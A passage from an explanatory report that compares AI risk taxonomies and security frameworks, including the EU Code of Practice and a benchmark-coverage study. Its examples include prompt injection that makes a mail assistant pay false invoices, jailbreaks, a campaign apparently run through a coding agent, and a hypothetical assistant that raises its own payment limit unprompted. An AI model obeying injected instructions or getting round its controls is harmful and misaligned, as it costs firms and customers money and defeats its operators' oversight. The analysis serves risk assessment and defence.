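A comparison of this kind can reveal only gaps that the taxonomy has a category for. A comparison using the August 2024 taxonomy could not have shown that laws neglect multi-agent risks, because that version had no category for them. Starting from a new list of risks, as *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* did for workplace agents, can expose gaps in the taxonomy itself.

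### What the repository can be used for

Neil Thompson, one of the repository's authors, told ITPro that the team was starting with a comprehensive checklist and planned to use it to find shortcomings in how organisations respond. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Slattery gave the example of attacks on AI systems. An organisation that knows about this category can set up security protocols or hire testers to try to break in.

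The repository helps less with the steps that follow. Slattery and colleagues write that it has no criteria for deciding whether a particular system poses a risk, though they hope it will help auditors develop some. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, whose own taxonomy leads to grades, object that it doesn't show how to measure individual risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative refers people to a separate expert survey on which risks matter most, and advises them to keep reported incidents apart from predicted risks.

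Slattery and colleagues also warn that the database doesn't show how risks interact and doesn't separate causes, such as poor training, from the harms they lead to. An assessor who scored every relevant entry and added up the scores could count a badly trained model, its false answer and the user's loss as three risks, although they belong to one scenario.

Other organisations have built sets of controls and governance tools on the repository, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Shared categories make their work easier to compare, but a gap in the taxonomy can spread to all of it. The category numbers also differ between sources. The Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository's main web page, uses 4.2 for fraud and 4.3 for cyberattacks and weapons, while the April 2025 edition of the paper reverses them. A firm that entered only "4.2" in its risk register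 could test its mail assistant for the wrong danger.

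## Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

Security specialists distinguish between AI as the target of an attack and AI as the instrument of one, two roles that the MIT repository's entity field leaves out. But they use several sets of names for these roles, and some of their best-known lists cover mainly one.

### What an assessor needs to find out

When AI is the target, the assessor studies one system and asks how often attacks on it succeed, what its owner would lose and which defences would help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firm's mail assistant receives 200 messages a year with hidden instructions, one in 100 takes control of it, and each takeover costs the firm $5,000. The expected loss is $10,000 a year. The firm could reduce that loss by filtering messages better, so that fewer takeovers happen, or by limiting payments, so that it loses less in each one.

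When an attacker uses AI as a tool, the system may be working as designed, and the losses can fall on people who have never dealt with its owner. The assessor has to estimate how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do, and how exposed the victims are. Suppose a fraudster can write 1,000 convincing letters a month by hand, 15,000 with an old model and 20,000 with a new one, and that one letter in 100 works. The fraudster has 10, 150 or 200 victims a month. The new model is used in 200 frauds a month but adds only 50 to what the old one allowed. If half the victims had phoned to check before paying, all these figures would halve without any change to the models.

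*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a case from February 2026 in which an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The attacker reportedly used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to break into devices. The devices had weak passwords and no second login check, so their owners could have prevented much of the damage regardless of what the AI services did.

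The two kinds of attack also call for different defences. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a security company's classification of AI threats, describes malicious use of AI as a problem of "productivity and volume". These attacks are more numerous and change faster, though existing detection tools may still catch many of them. Attacks on AI have more to do with whom and what a firm trusts, including its software suppliers, and Sophos recommends dealing with them through policy and secure design.

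Sophos also objects to statistics that combine attacks on AI with attacks that use AI. Suppose that incidents of AI-written phishing rise from 10 to 70 while attacks on AI systems stay at 10. "AI-related incidents" have then risen by 300%, from 20 to 80, but a firm that responds by strengthening its mail assistant's defences has misread the figure, because the whole increase came from phishing.

### "Adversarial AI" and "offensive AI"

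*Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) uses "adversarial AI" for the study of attacks on AI models and "offensive AI" for the deliberate use of AI to violate the security or privacy of any target. The paper found that some writers treat the terms as synonyms. Others assume that adversarial AI is always malicious, or that offensive AI always works through adversarial techniques.

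Their evidence, which comes from reviewing literature and talking to people in the field, shows that the confusion exists but not how common it is. They cite one academic paper and one news article as examples, and mention an earlier study in which members of the public took AI's offensive potential to include job losses and careless development.

Their own use of "offensive" also varies. In one passage it requires an intention to harm somebody, but in another it includes a security team using an AI tool to test its own system.

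Their diagram has one region for the security of AI systems and, inside it, a smaller one for the security of AI models. A third region, for offensive AI, overlaps both. Its five cases can also be laid out as a grid:

| What somebody attacks | Without using AI | Using AI |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model | Misspelling words so that a spam filter misses them | Having one language model search for ways past another's safeguards |
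| The software around the model | Exploiting a bug in a code library | Having an AI tool scan for weaknesses |
| Any other target | Outside the diagram | Writing phishing mail with a language model |

The overlap consists of the top two cells in the right-hand column, where somebody uses AI to attack AI. Whether the theft through the mail assistant belongs there depends on how the outsider writes the hidden instructions. Typing them by hand puts the attack in the top left cell, but having a language model write them moves it into the overlap, although the firm loses the same money. The next step, in which the outsider uses the captured assistant to pay a false invoice, needs a separate entry at the bottom right.

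The grid sorts attacks by what the attacker uses and what the attack targets, so it can't show that the same system was both tool and target. Schröer and colleagues do discuss such cases in their text, describing attackers who bypass a chatbot's safeguards and then use it to prepare other attacks.

They also distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, using two examples in which an attacker tries to get an email assistant to reveal earlier messages. They call the attack prompt injection when the assistant's instructions don't mention earlier messages, and a jailbreak when the instructions forbid revealing them and the attacker tells the assistant to forget its rules. The name for the same leak can therefore depend on whether the owner wrote a rule against it, and a firm that tests only for jailbreaks could miss leaks it hasn't forbidden.

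### Two questions instead of one label

For each AI system in an incident, a firm can ask both whether somebody attacked it and whether somebody used it to harm anyone other than themselves, so the firm doesn't have to choose between the roles of target and tool. The second question covers harm to the firm itself when an outsider takes over its own assistant.

| Attacked? | Used to harm others? | Example with the mail assistant | What to assess |
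|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | An outsider floods it with messages until it stops working | Its capacity, and the cost of an outage |
| No | Yes | A dishonest employee has it send customers false bank details | How much it helps the employee, and whether customers check |
| Yes | Yes | Hidden text makes it send out files and pay a false invoice | How often takeovers succeed, and what a captured assistant can do |
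| No | No | It misreads an amount and overpays a supplier | How often it makes mistakes |

When both answers are yes, the firm needs both assessments, because the expected harm is the rate of takeovers multiplied by the damage each one does. In the earlier example, two takeovers a year cost the firm $10,000. Suppose that in each takeover the assistant also sends false payment requests, and two customers pay $3,000 each. Customers then lose $12,000 a year, which is over half of the total damage and is missed by a team that looks only at the firm's losses. If the team studies only misuse, it can estimate the $6,000 that customers lose per takeover but doesn't know how many takeovers to expect.

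A register with two yes-or-no columns also avoids counting the theft twice, which could easily happen with separate registers for attacks on AI and attacks with AI.

Sophos wants its taxonomy to label incidents quickly and unambiguously, but its two main categories, use of AI and targeting of AI, don't handle mixed cases consistently. Sophos classifies hijacking an AI workflow to send malicious content to its users as use of AI, but it classifies compromising an agent's mail tool to secretly copy messages to an outside address as targeting of AI. In both cases, an attacker subverts an AI system and then uses it to do harm. Sophos also puts fake installers for popular AI products under targeting, although these attack the people who download them and may involve no AI at all.

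### When nobody attacks or misuses the AI

Overpaying a supplier is an ordinary mistake, but the row with two noes can also include more worrying behavior. Suppose the mail assistant can't clear a backlog of bills within its payment limit, so it finds a way to raise the limit and pays them. Nobody attacked the assistant or told it to change the limit.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST (technical standards), NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity), uses the term "SI control incident". (SI stands for "super intelligence", which recent NIST documents use where earlier editions had "artificial intelligence".) In these incidents, an AI agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and these actions compromise the operator's limits or safeguards. Examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised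 contact with outsiders.

The agencies identify a control incident by its *source*, which is an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its *target*, which can be a computer system or the information in it. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without anyone telling it to.

The agencies don't treat hidden instructions as the cause of a control incident, because an agent that obeys them is following somebody's instructions. An unauthorised payment of $5,000 is a control incident if the assistant raised its own limit, but not if an outsider's message told it to. At first, the firm may know only that no manager approved the payment. To find the cause, it needs a record of what the assistant read and did beforehand.

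This is a practical reason to follow the agencies' advice to keep evidence and build ways to stop an agent quickly. The firm can stop the assistant before it knows the cause, but it needs the evidence to decide what to repair. The agencies also recommend criteria for near-misses, such as when the bank blocks an attempt to raise the limit.

A third question covers these cases: did the AI break a rule or get around a control without anyone telling it to? A register that records only attacks and misuse would either leave the incident out or list it with the misread invoices.

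### How the main security lists treat each role

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has separate documents for attacks on AI and for the wider effects of AI on cybersecurity. The first, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by five features: the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It excludes failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy.

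Their index for generative AI groups attacks under headings such as availability, integrity and privacy. The heading closest to attacks that use AI is "misuse violations", which contains one technique, prompt injection. The index lists *indirect* prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in material the system reads, under availability, integrity and privacy but not misuse. The mail assistant's takeover therefore appears as an attack that harms the assistant's owner, and the index has no entry for the harm to the firm's customers. The index uses the same identifier in all three places, which helps a firm avoid counting the technique three times.

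This taxonomy doesn't cover a fraudster who writes letters with an unrestricted model, because the fraudster hasn't attacked an AI system. That limit is reasonable for a document about attacks on AI, but it makes the taxonomy a poor checklist for "AI security" as a whole.

NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on November 9, with comments due by December 18. The draft still covers attacks on AI, but it focuses on AI agents and adds an index of attacks on them, so it should describe systems like the mail assistant in more detail.

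NIST's other document covers both roles. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, published a preliminary draft with three focus areas:

- "Secure" covers the protection of an organisation's AI systems.
- "Defend" covers the use of AI to improve an organisation's defences.
- "Thwart" covers resilience against attacks that use AI.

"Thwart" covers AI as an instrument of attack, from the potential victim's point of view. It can lead a firm to ask whether its staff would recognise a cloned voice, but it isn't designed to measure how much a particular model helps the person cloning it. The model's developer has to assess that.

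NIST draws the three areas as overlapping circles, and in the draft it asked reviewers whether to present them side by side or separately. The project's page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the comments as under review.

ATLAS is a catalogue of attack methods from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Sophos counts 16 tactics and 84 techniques in the November 2025 version and says that updates in 2026 added material on agents. Sophos describes attacks on AI as the catalogue's focus and attacks with AI as peripheral. MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, covers cyberattacks in general. But according to Sophos, a June 2026 analysis by the AI developer Anthropic found that ATT&CK had no entries for what distinguishes the most capable attackers' use of AI, such as having a model run a whole operation and decide what to try next.

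The network equipment company Cisco tries to cover everything in one framework. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 attacker objectives, from "goal hijacking" to "system misuse", along with 40 techniques and 112 more specific variants. A second part lists 25 types of harmful content, some of which, such as false answers, can occur without an attacker. The framework is therefore broader than the others, but an agent that raises its own payment limit still fits poorly, because the first part classifies attackers' goals and the second classifies content.

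Chang and colleagues compare their framework with others on seven dimensions. They rate their own framework "yes" on all seven and ATLAS "no" on four, including coverage of agents and tools. They chose the dimensions themselves, and the later additions to ATLAS may have made that rating out of date.

The breadth also makes the categories overlap. The theft through the mail assistant could go under goal hijacking for the hidden instructions, data privacy violations for the files, privilege compromise for the misuse of the assistant's authority to pay, and system misuse for the fraud. Listing it under all four is useful for planning tests, but not for counting incidents. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that one technique can serve several objectives, but their numbering assigns each technique to only one. Their report also uses OB-002 for data theft in one place and for jailbreaks in another.

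### Three incidents

In 2025, hackers used malicious software called LameHug against Ukrainian government targets. Sophos reports that the program prompted a language model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to write commands during the attack. The commands differed from one computer to the next, which made the program harder to recognise. Ukraine's computer emergency team attributed the program, with moderate confidence, to the hacking group APT28. In Sophos's account, the hackers misused the model but did not attack it.

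An older attack that Schröer and colleagues cite is an example of the reverse. It made MathGPT, a service that answers mathematical questions, unavailable. The damage was the loss of the service, and the attacker didn't need to use MathGPT against anyone else.

This section needs an older case partly because attacks on AI are harder to detect than attacks with AI. Every dated incident Sophos describes is an attack that used AI. Sophos also notes that attempts to copy a model or extract its training data often look like normal activity unless someone tracks patterns in the requests over time. The shortage of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

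In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign that it called GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Sophos, the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 government and critical infrastructure targets. People chose the strategy, while the agent searched for weaknesses, broke into systems and decided what to try next.

Sophos classifies the campaign only as use of AI. But Chang and colleagues note that Anthropic trains its models to limit harmful output, so the group probably had to get past Claude's safeguards first. If it did, the campaign was also an attack on AI. If Claude never refused anything, the campaign was only misuse, though the harm to the targets would be the same.

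The next table places the incidents according to how each framework describes its categories. The likely owners in the last row are a judgement.

| | LameHug | MathGPT | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked or used? | Used | Attacked | Used, and probably attacked |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | No category | Availability violation | Misuse violation, if the group bypassed safeguards |
| NIST's cyber profile | Thwart | Secure | Thwart, for the targets |
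| MITRE ATLAS | At the edge | Central | At the edge, apart from any bypassing of safeguards |
| Cisco's framework | System misuse | Availability abuse | Jailbreak and system misuse |
| Likely owner | The targets' security teams and the model's host | The team that runs the service | The targets' security teams and Anthropic |

Two of the three incidents need more than one party to handle them. In the GTG-1002 campaign, only Anthropic could close the group's Claude accounts, but it had to leave the server repairs to the targets' security teams. The division of work is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May 2026 meeting with more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

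### Should safety and security be separate?

Some researchers would divide the work by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as resilience against deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

They illustrate the difference with a message that might change on its way from one person to another. To detect random noise, the sender can attach a checksum, a number calculated from the message. If the message changes, the number will usually no longer match. Detecting an attacker's changes requires a code that depends on a secret key, because an attacker can alter the message and calculate a new checksum.

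The mail assistant has the same problem. Checking that an invoice's items add up to its total catches many honest mistakes, but a fraudster can easily write a false invoice that adds up. Past mistakes can also help predict future ones if conditions stay similar, but they are less useful for predicting attacks, because an attacker looks for cases the tests left out.

Lin and colleagues argue that a clear boundary between AI safety and AI security would help researchers choose suitable methods, funders divide their money and legislators write better rules. For example, safety rules could emphasise testing before release, while security rules could set standards for protecting systems and responding to incidents. The fields also require different skills, such as value alignment for safety and cryptography for security.

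This is a good reason to have separate specialists, but a weaker reason to divide up dangers the same way. Lin and colleagues themselves describe failures that cross the boundary. An attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can make it crash, and a system that accepts input without enough checking is easier for an attacker to manipulate. Fixing a problem on one side can also create a weakness on the other.

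Their definitions also leave some misuse without a clear category. When the fraudster uses an unrestricted model, the fraud isn't obviously a safety failure, because the fraudster intends the harm, and it isn't a security failure as they define it, because the fraudster doesn't attack the model. Lin and colleagues put deliberate misuse under security in their discussion, but they note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use under safety. Two organisations could assign this fraud to different teams, and within one organisation the safety and security teams could each assume that the other was responsible.

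Chang and colleagues prefer to treat safety and security together because a single attack can involve both. An attacker might use a jailbreak, which security specialists study, to make a model produce hate speech or malicious code, which content specialists study. Cisco's framework lists five kinds of jailbreak and 25 types of harmful content. If a security team tested each jailbreak once and a safety team tested each type of content once, without jailbreaks, they would run 30 tests in total. Testing every combination of jailbreak and content would take 125 tests. A model could pass most of the 30 tests but still fail on a combination that neither team tried.

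A firm can therefore let specialists run their own tests but give each scenario a single owner who sees all the results. The same applies to defences. A payment limit that the bank enforces would reduce the damage from a misread invoice, hidden instructions or an assistant that tries to raise its own limit. If the firm strictly divides its budget between safety and security, each team has a reason to leave the limit for the other to fund.

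## The EU Code of Practice: types, sources and four named risks

Developers that sell the most advanced AI models in the European Union can't choose all their risk categories themselves. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires them to evaluate their models, assess and reduce *systemic risks*, report serious incidents and protect the models from intruders. The Act defines systemic risk in general terms and gives some examples, but companies work from the list in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

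The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants, and companies that follow the Code have a simple way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must find their own way to show compliance. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which appeared in July 2025. The chapter applies only to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

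### One taxonomy made of four lists

The chapter's first appendix contains four lists, and each has a different job.

| List | Contents |
|---|---|
| Types of risk | Risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole |
| Nature of the risk | Three essential characteristics and six contributing ones, such as speed and irreversibility |
| Sources of risk | 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and circumstances |
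| Specified risks | CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation |

A capability is something a model can do, such as finding weaknesses in software. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as inventing facts. An affordance is something the model's setup makes possible, such as access to a bank account. The same group includes circumstances like the number of users.

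The Code's types classify risks by what they damage and its sources by where they come from, but its four specified risks follow no single principle. One is a kind of weapon, one is a kind of attack, one is an effect on people's beliefs and behavior, and one is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. An agent that escapes its operators and breaks into a power company's computers could count as both an attack and a loss of control.

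Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that the five types overlap "in some cases". For example, a cyberattack on hospitals threatens public health, safety and public security. As with HAZOP's repeated prompts, the overlap can help a company notice the attack. But the company must also decide whether its model's "overall" systemic risk is acceptable. The Code prescribes no method for combining the separate risks, so the company itself must avoid counting the hospital attack three times.

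### How Measure 2.1 builds a list

Measure 2.1 of the Code turns these lists into a set of risks for one model. A company has to take four steps:

1. It compiles the risks that could come from the model and might be systemic, starting from the five types. It draws on the Code's examples, which include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to the environment, and on research, incident reports and near-misses.
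2. It analyses each risk's nature and sources.
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the firms that build on the model.
4. It adds the four specified risks, whatever the first three steps produced.

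The company then writes scenarios for every risk on the resulting list, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It must also set limits in advance. For the four specified risks, these must be measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. For any other risk, the company can use different criteria if tiers don't suit that risk.

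| Duty | The four specified risks | Any other risk |
|---|---|---|
| Put it on the final list | Always | Only if the company finds it systemic |
| Write scenarios, test and estimate | Always | Once it is on the list |
| Set measurable tiers | Always | Once it is on the list, unless tiers are unsuitable |
| Bring in outside evaluators | Yes, with exceptions | Once it is on the list, with the same exceptions |

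Suppose the developer of the mail assistant's language model learns that many firms' assistants have obeyed hidden instructions and paid false invoices. The developer could list this fraud in step 1 as a risk to society as a whole, because economic security is one of the Code's examples. In step 2 it would note that the model has access to payment tools, that nobody checks the payments, and that thousands of firms use it. The fraud might well affect the EU market and spread through the firms that build on the model. But older models obey hidden instructions too, so the developer could conclude in step 3 that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. The Code would then require no scenarios, tests or tiers for it.

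Before selling the model, the developer must send the Commission's AI Office a report describing how it identified the model's risks, including those it considered under the five types. The AI Office could question the reasoning, but only after the developer had decided which of those risks to assess. The developer would have no such choice about CBRN attacks or cyber offence, which are among the four risks the Code names.

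### A filter based on capability

The requirement that let the developer drop the fraud comes from the AI Act, so the drafters of the Code could not remove it. Its meaning is disputed. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish three readings:

- The whole category of risk must be new with the most advanced models. Almost nothing would qualify, since people could already use older models for cyberattacks and disinformation.
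- The level of risk must be significantly higher with the most advanced models.
- The risk must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them. False answers and large-scale discrimination would then qualify easily.

They would prefer the third reading but conclude that the second fits the law best. Suppose fraud causes €100 million of damage a year with older models and €105 million with the newest, while damage from cyberattacks rises from €1 million to €20 million. Under the second reading, only the cyberattacks are a systemic risk, although the fraud does over five times as much damage.

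It is hard to tell whether the Code requires an assessment of false answers. Hacker and colleagues report that error rates tend to fall as models improve, which suggests that the risk isn't specific to the best models. But a better model may express its remaining errors more convincingly, so people may be more likely to act on them. Whether the Code covers the risk depends on which effect is larger, and an assessor would have to study the risk in some depth to find out.

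An older model may also stop counting as advanced when stronger ones appear, even though its users and dangers haven't changed. Some harms don't depend on advanced models at all. Hacker and colleagues mention tools that make fake nude images of real people, which often run on fairly ordinary image models.

Lawmakers may have sensible reasons to limit the law's reach, such as sparing small companies or focusing regulators on the most likely sources of harm. Hacker and colleagues accept these reasons but would write them into the law as limits on which *models* have duties, separate from the definition of a systemic *risk*. This is the better design for a taxonomy because it keeps the list of dangers intact for the companies still covered. The current filter lets a company with a powerful model exclude a serious danger because weaker models pose it too.

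Developers don't apply the filter to the four specified risks, because the drafters have already judged them systemic. A developer can't exclude cyber offence by arguing that an older model would help attackers just as much, though it can use that evidence when estimating the risk.

### Interactions and theft as sources

The Code includes risks between AI systems only in its list of sources, not among the specified risks. The propensities it lists include "colluding" with other AI systems and conflict or poor coordination with them. The circumstances it lists include interactions with other models and systems.

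There is a good argument for treating collusion as a source of risk. Two agents might collude to break into a bank, which already falls under cyber offence, or to avoid being shut down, which already falls under loss of control. If collusion were a fifth specified risk, a company might count the same event twice. As a source, it can contribute to any risk on the list.

The drawback is that developers study a source only as part of a risk they are assessing. In the earlier case where a supplier's AI agent confirms a false invoice, the harm is ordinary fraud, which may have been dropped at step 3. The developer then has no reason to study the interaction that caused it. The Code also requires each company to assess the risks "stemming from the model", and the supplier's agent may run on another company's model. Each developer could find its own model acceptable without anyone assessing the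 two together, as could happen with two reactors on one site. Hacker and colleagues list interactions between agents among the systemic risks that EU law overlooks, and their framework has a separate level for failures involving several models.

The Code also separates attacks on AI from attacks with AI, though it doesn't use those terms. It classifies a model's vulnerability to theft as a source of risk, and a separate commitment requires companies to protect their models from outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers. Harm that a thief could do with a stolen model, such as launching large cyberattacks, falls under a specified risk.

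In this order, theft matters because of what it leads to. For example, a company doesn't have to follow the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, because a thief would gain little from it. The owner might still lose years of investment, but the AI Act is not meant to prevent that kind of commercial loss.

The arrangement works less well when an outsider hijacks the mail assistant without taking a copy of the model. The security commitment covers unauthorised release, access and theft. The closest entries in the list of sources are the removal of a model's guardrails, poor reliability and access to tools. No entry names hijacking, which is a serious gap for agents that read other people's messages, although a developer could include it under any of these three because the list is explicitly incomplete.

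### What the drafts listed, moved and dropped

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed six risks that companies would have to treat as systemic. The list has since been cut to four, and large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research no longer have entries of their own.

The second draft, which the European Commission dates to December 19, 2024, made automated research part of a broader entry on the loss of human oversight. It kept discrimination but described it as a result of models' propensities, so it could be argued that discrimination didn't qualify as a systemic risk because such risks have to come from capabilities. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to an optional list.

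| Danger | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Large-scale discrimination | Required | Required | Optional | Example to draw on |
| Loss of privacy | Suggested | To consider | Optional | Example to draw on |
| Sexual images of children, or of adults without consent | Open question | To consider | Optional | Example to draw on |
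| Environmental damage | Suggested | To consider | Left out | Example to draw on |

The wording of the task also changed. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies commit to "selecting" risks significant enough to assess further. The final version has them "identifying" the risks that come from the model.

The list of characteristics also shrank. The first draft included the actor behind a risk and the intent, which are two of the three fields in the MIT repository's causal taxonomy, and it gave "gradual" and "sudden" as possible speeds. The final version omits actor and intent and mentions only high speed, so nothing in the list prompts a company to look for harms that build up slowly.

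The Centre for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, points out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that companies had to define an unacceptable level only for the required risks. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the company had identified and did not have to look for others. So when a risk moved to the optional list, companies no longer had to define an unacceptable level for it, and outside assessors did not have to check it if the company left it out.

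The drafters defended the change partly by pointing to other laws, including the EU's data protection rules and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. CDT replied that these laws leave gaps. Most duties in the AI Act that protect fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, not to the models inside them. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a model's developer may run neither. If the developer leaves the firm that builds a hiring tool to deal with discrimination, that firm may lack the training data needed to find the cause.

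In a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), CDT and other organisations and researchers answered further arguments, including that the Code should be easy to follow and so should resemble the safety frameworks companies already had. The signatories objected that only one of the frameworks cited in support of this argument made a meaningful attempt to cover human rights and child abuse images. If the list of risks follows existing practice, it will leave out dangers that companies have so far neglected.

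Another argument was that such harms arise mainly in finished systems. This is partly true, since a biased hiring tool does its harm at the firm that uses it. But a bias the model learned in training can reach every tool built on it, and only the model's developer can change the training. Assessing the risk in both the model and the finished system would duplicate some work, but that seems a smaller problem than having the people responsible for each rely on the other to do it.

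The last argument was about capabilities. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. Hacker and colleagues find the wider evidence mixed, because training can reduce open bias in larger models, while hidden bias seems to grow with size in some model families. They still conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk, mainly because so many firms use the most advanced models.

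Companies disagreed about whether to focus on a short list of extreme risks. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, Hugging Face warned that work on the listed categories would leave fewer resources for risks with more recent evidence behind them. It also doubted that testing a model without its context was the right way to handle those risks, which partly supports the drafters. In its comments on the third draft, also titled *EU AI Act* (2025), it objected that two of the "most problematic" categories had become fixed. A longer list would also cost companies more, because they must pay for the scenarios, tests and tiers that come with each required risk.

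Hacker and colleagues call the final version a compromise. Discrimination, privacy and the environment came back as examples that companies must draw on in step 1, though companies can still drop them in step 3. Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies and the AI Office will give them much attention in practice, since the focus is on the four specified risks.

### Counting test questions: Bench-2-CoP

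If naming risks directs attention to them, tests should eventually cover them. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how well existing tests matched the Code. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the 194,955 questions in six public benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities they test, then grouped the labels under the four specified risks.

| Specified risk | Labels counted | Published coverage | Largest component |
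|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Hallucination (104,640) |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | Tendency to use capabilities harmfully (1,857) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness (1,353) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment (813) |

Prandi and colleagues conclude that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping but almost unable to measure the other three risks. No questions covered three capabilities related to loss of control: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automating AI research.

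The figure for manipulation depends on how Prandi and colleagues matched sources to risks, because the Code lists both but doesn't say which sources belong to which risk. They counted hallucination and discriminatory bias as parts of manipulation, and these two supply 94% of its labels. But the Code defines harmful manipulation as the *strategic* distortion of beliefs or behavior by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, and a model that gets a date wrong in a history quiz isn't targeting anyone. The match would have been easier to defend under the Code's first draft, whose entry on manipulation included misinformation.

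Only 642 questions received the label for the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. If only those count, coverage falls from 88.2% to 0.3%. Similar cuts to the other risks leave 17 questions on CBRN capabilities and 31 on offensive cyber capabilities. Prandi and colleagues found that the misalignment questions were mostly exam questions on ethical theory. Without them, loss of control has 31 labels left. On this narrower count, the six benchmarks test none of the four risks well. That supports the paper's general warning about relying on public benchmarks, but not its claim that manipulation is the exception.

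The percentages also count some labels twice. Lawlessness appears under both CBRN and cyber offence, and misalignment under both manipulation and loss of control. A question can have several labels, and the paper's detailed tables contain 212,484 labels for 194,955 questions. The 88.2% is therefore a ratio of labels to questions, and the true share of questions may be lower.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, shows how much this can add to a total. The classifier gave 1,852 labels for harmful use of capabilities, 1,852 for hallucination and 1,855 for unreliability. These counts are nearly identical, so it probably attached all three labels to mostly the same questions. Those 1,852 labels make up over half of the figure for CBRN, even though the classifier found no question in this benchmark that tests CBRN capabilities.

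Prandi and colleagues checked the classifier against human experts on a sample of 597 questions and found good agreement. But if only 17 questions in the corpus concern CBRN capabilities, the sample probably contained none of them. The check therefore supports the classifier's accuracy on common categories but provides only weak evidence for rare ones.

The choice of benchmarks matters even more than the labels. The corpus consists mostly of general tests of knowledge and reasoning, plus one large benchmark on bias. Prandi and colleagues chose from tests that five leading developers had reported using, and added Humanity's Last Exam. Their longer list included SecureBio, which two of the developers had used, but it didn't make the final six. Prandi and colleagues also left out the specialised and often confidential evaluations that outside groups such as METR and Apollo carry out for developers.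 The zeros for self-replication and evading oversight therefore show only that these six benchmarks don't test for them.

They reply that confidential tests do little for public accountability, which is a fair point. An outsider can't check a company's assessment of loss of control using results that the company keeps to itself. Benchmarks also matter under the Code because a company can skip the outside evaluation of a new model if it shows that the model is as safe as an earlier one, partly by showing that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. If those benchmarks barely test a risk, those scores prove little about it. However, the company must also rule out new scenarios and other relevant differences between the models.

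### A public dashboard for the four risks

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, September 2026) presents a tool that starts from the four specified risks instead of from popular tests. The team selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and ran them on 18 models. To match benchmarks to risks, they used the MIT repository to link each benchmark to specific harms, then linked those harms to the four risks. They kept only the benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence.

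Each model receives a question in its original form, then reworded in several ways, and finally placed in a realistic work setting with documents and instructions. The original form doesn't count toward the score, since it may have been in the model's training data. Higher scores mean safer behavior.

The dashboard lets users choose between a model's average score and its worst case, which takes the lowest result for each item. The worst case was 14 to 37 points lower than the average for all 18 models. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B had almost the same average, about 72, but their worst-case scores were 36 and 50. A criminal can keep rewording a request until the model complies, so the worst case is the better guide to deliberate misuse. The average may be more informative about mistakes in ordinary use.

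Users can also decide how much a model's capability should count against it. The formula is

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

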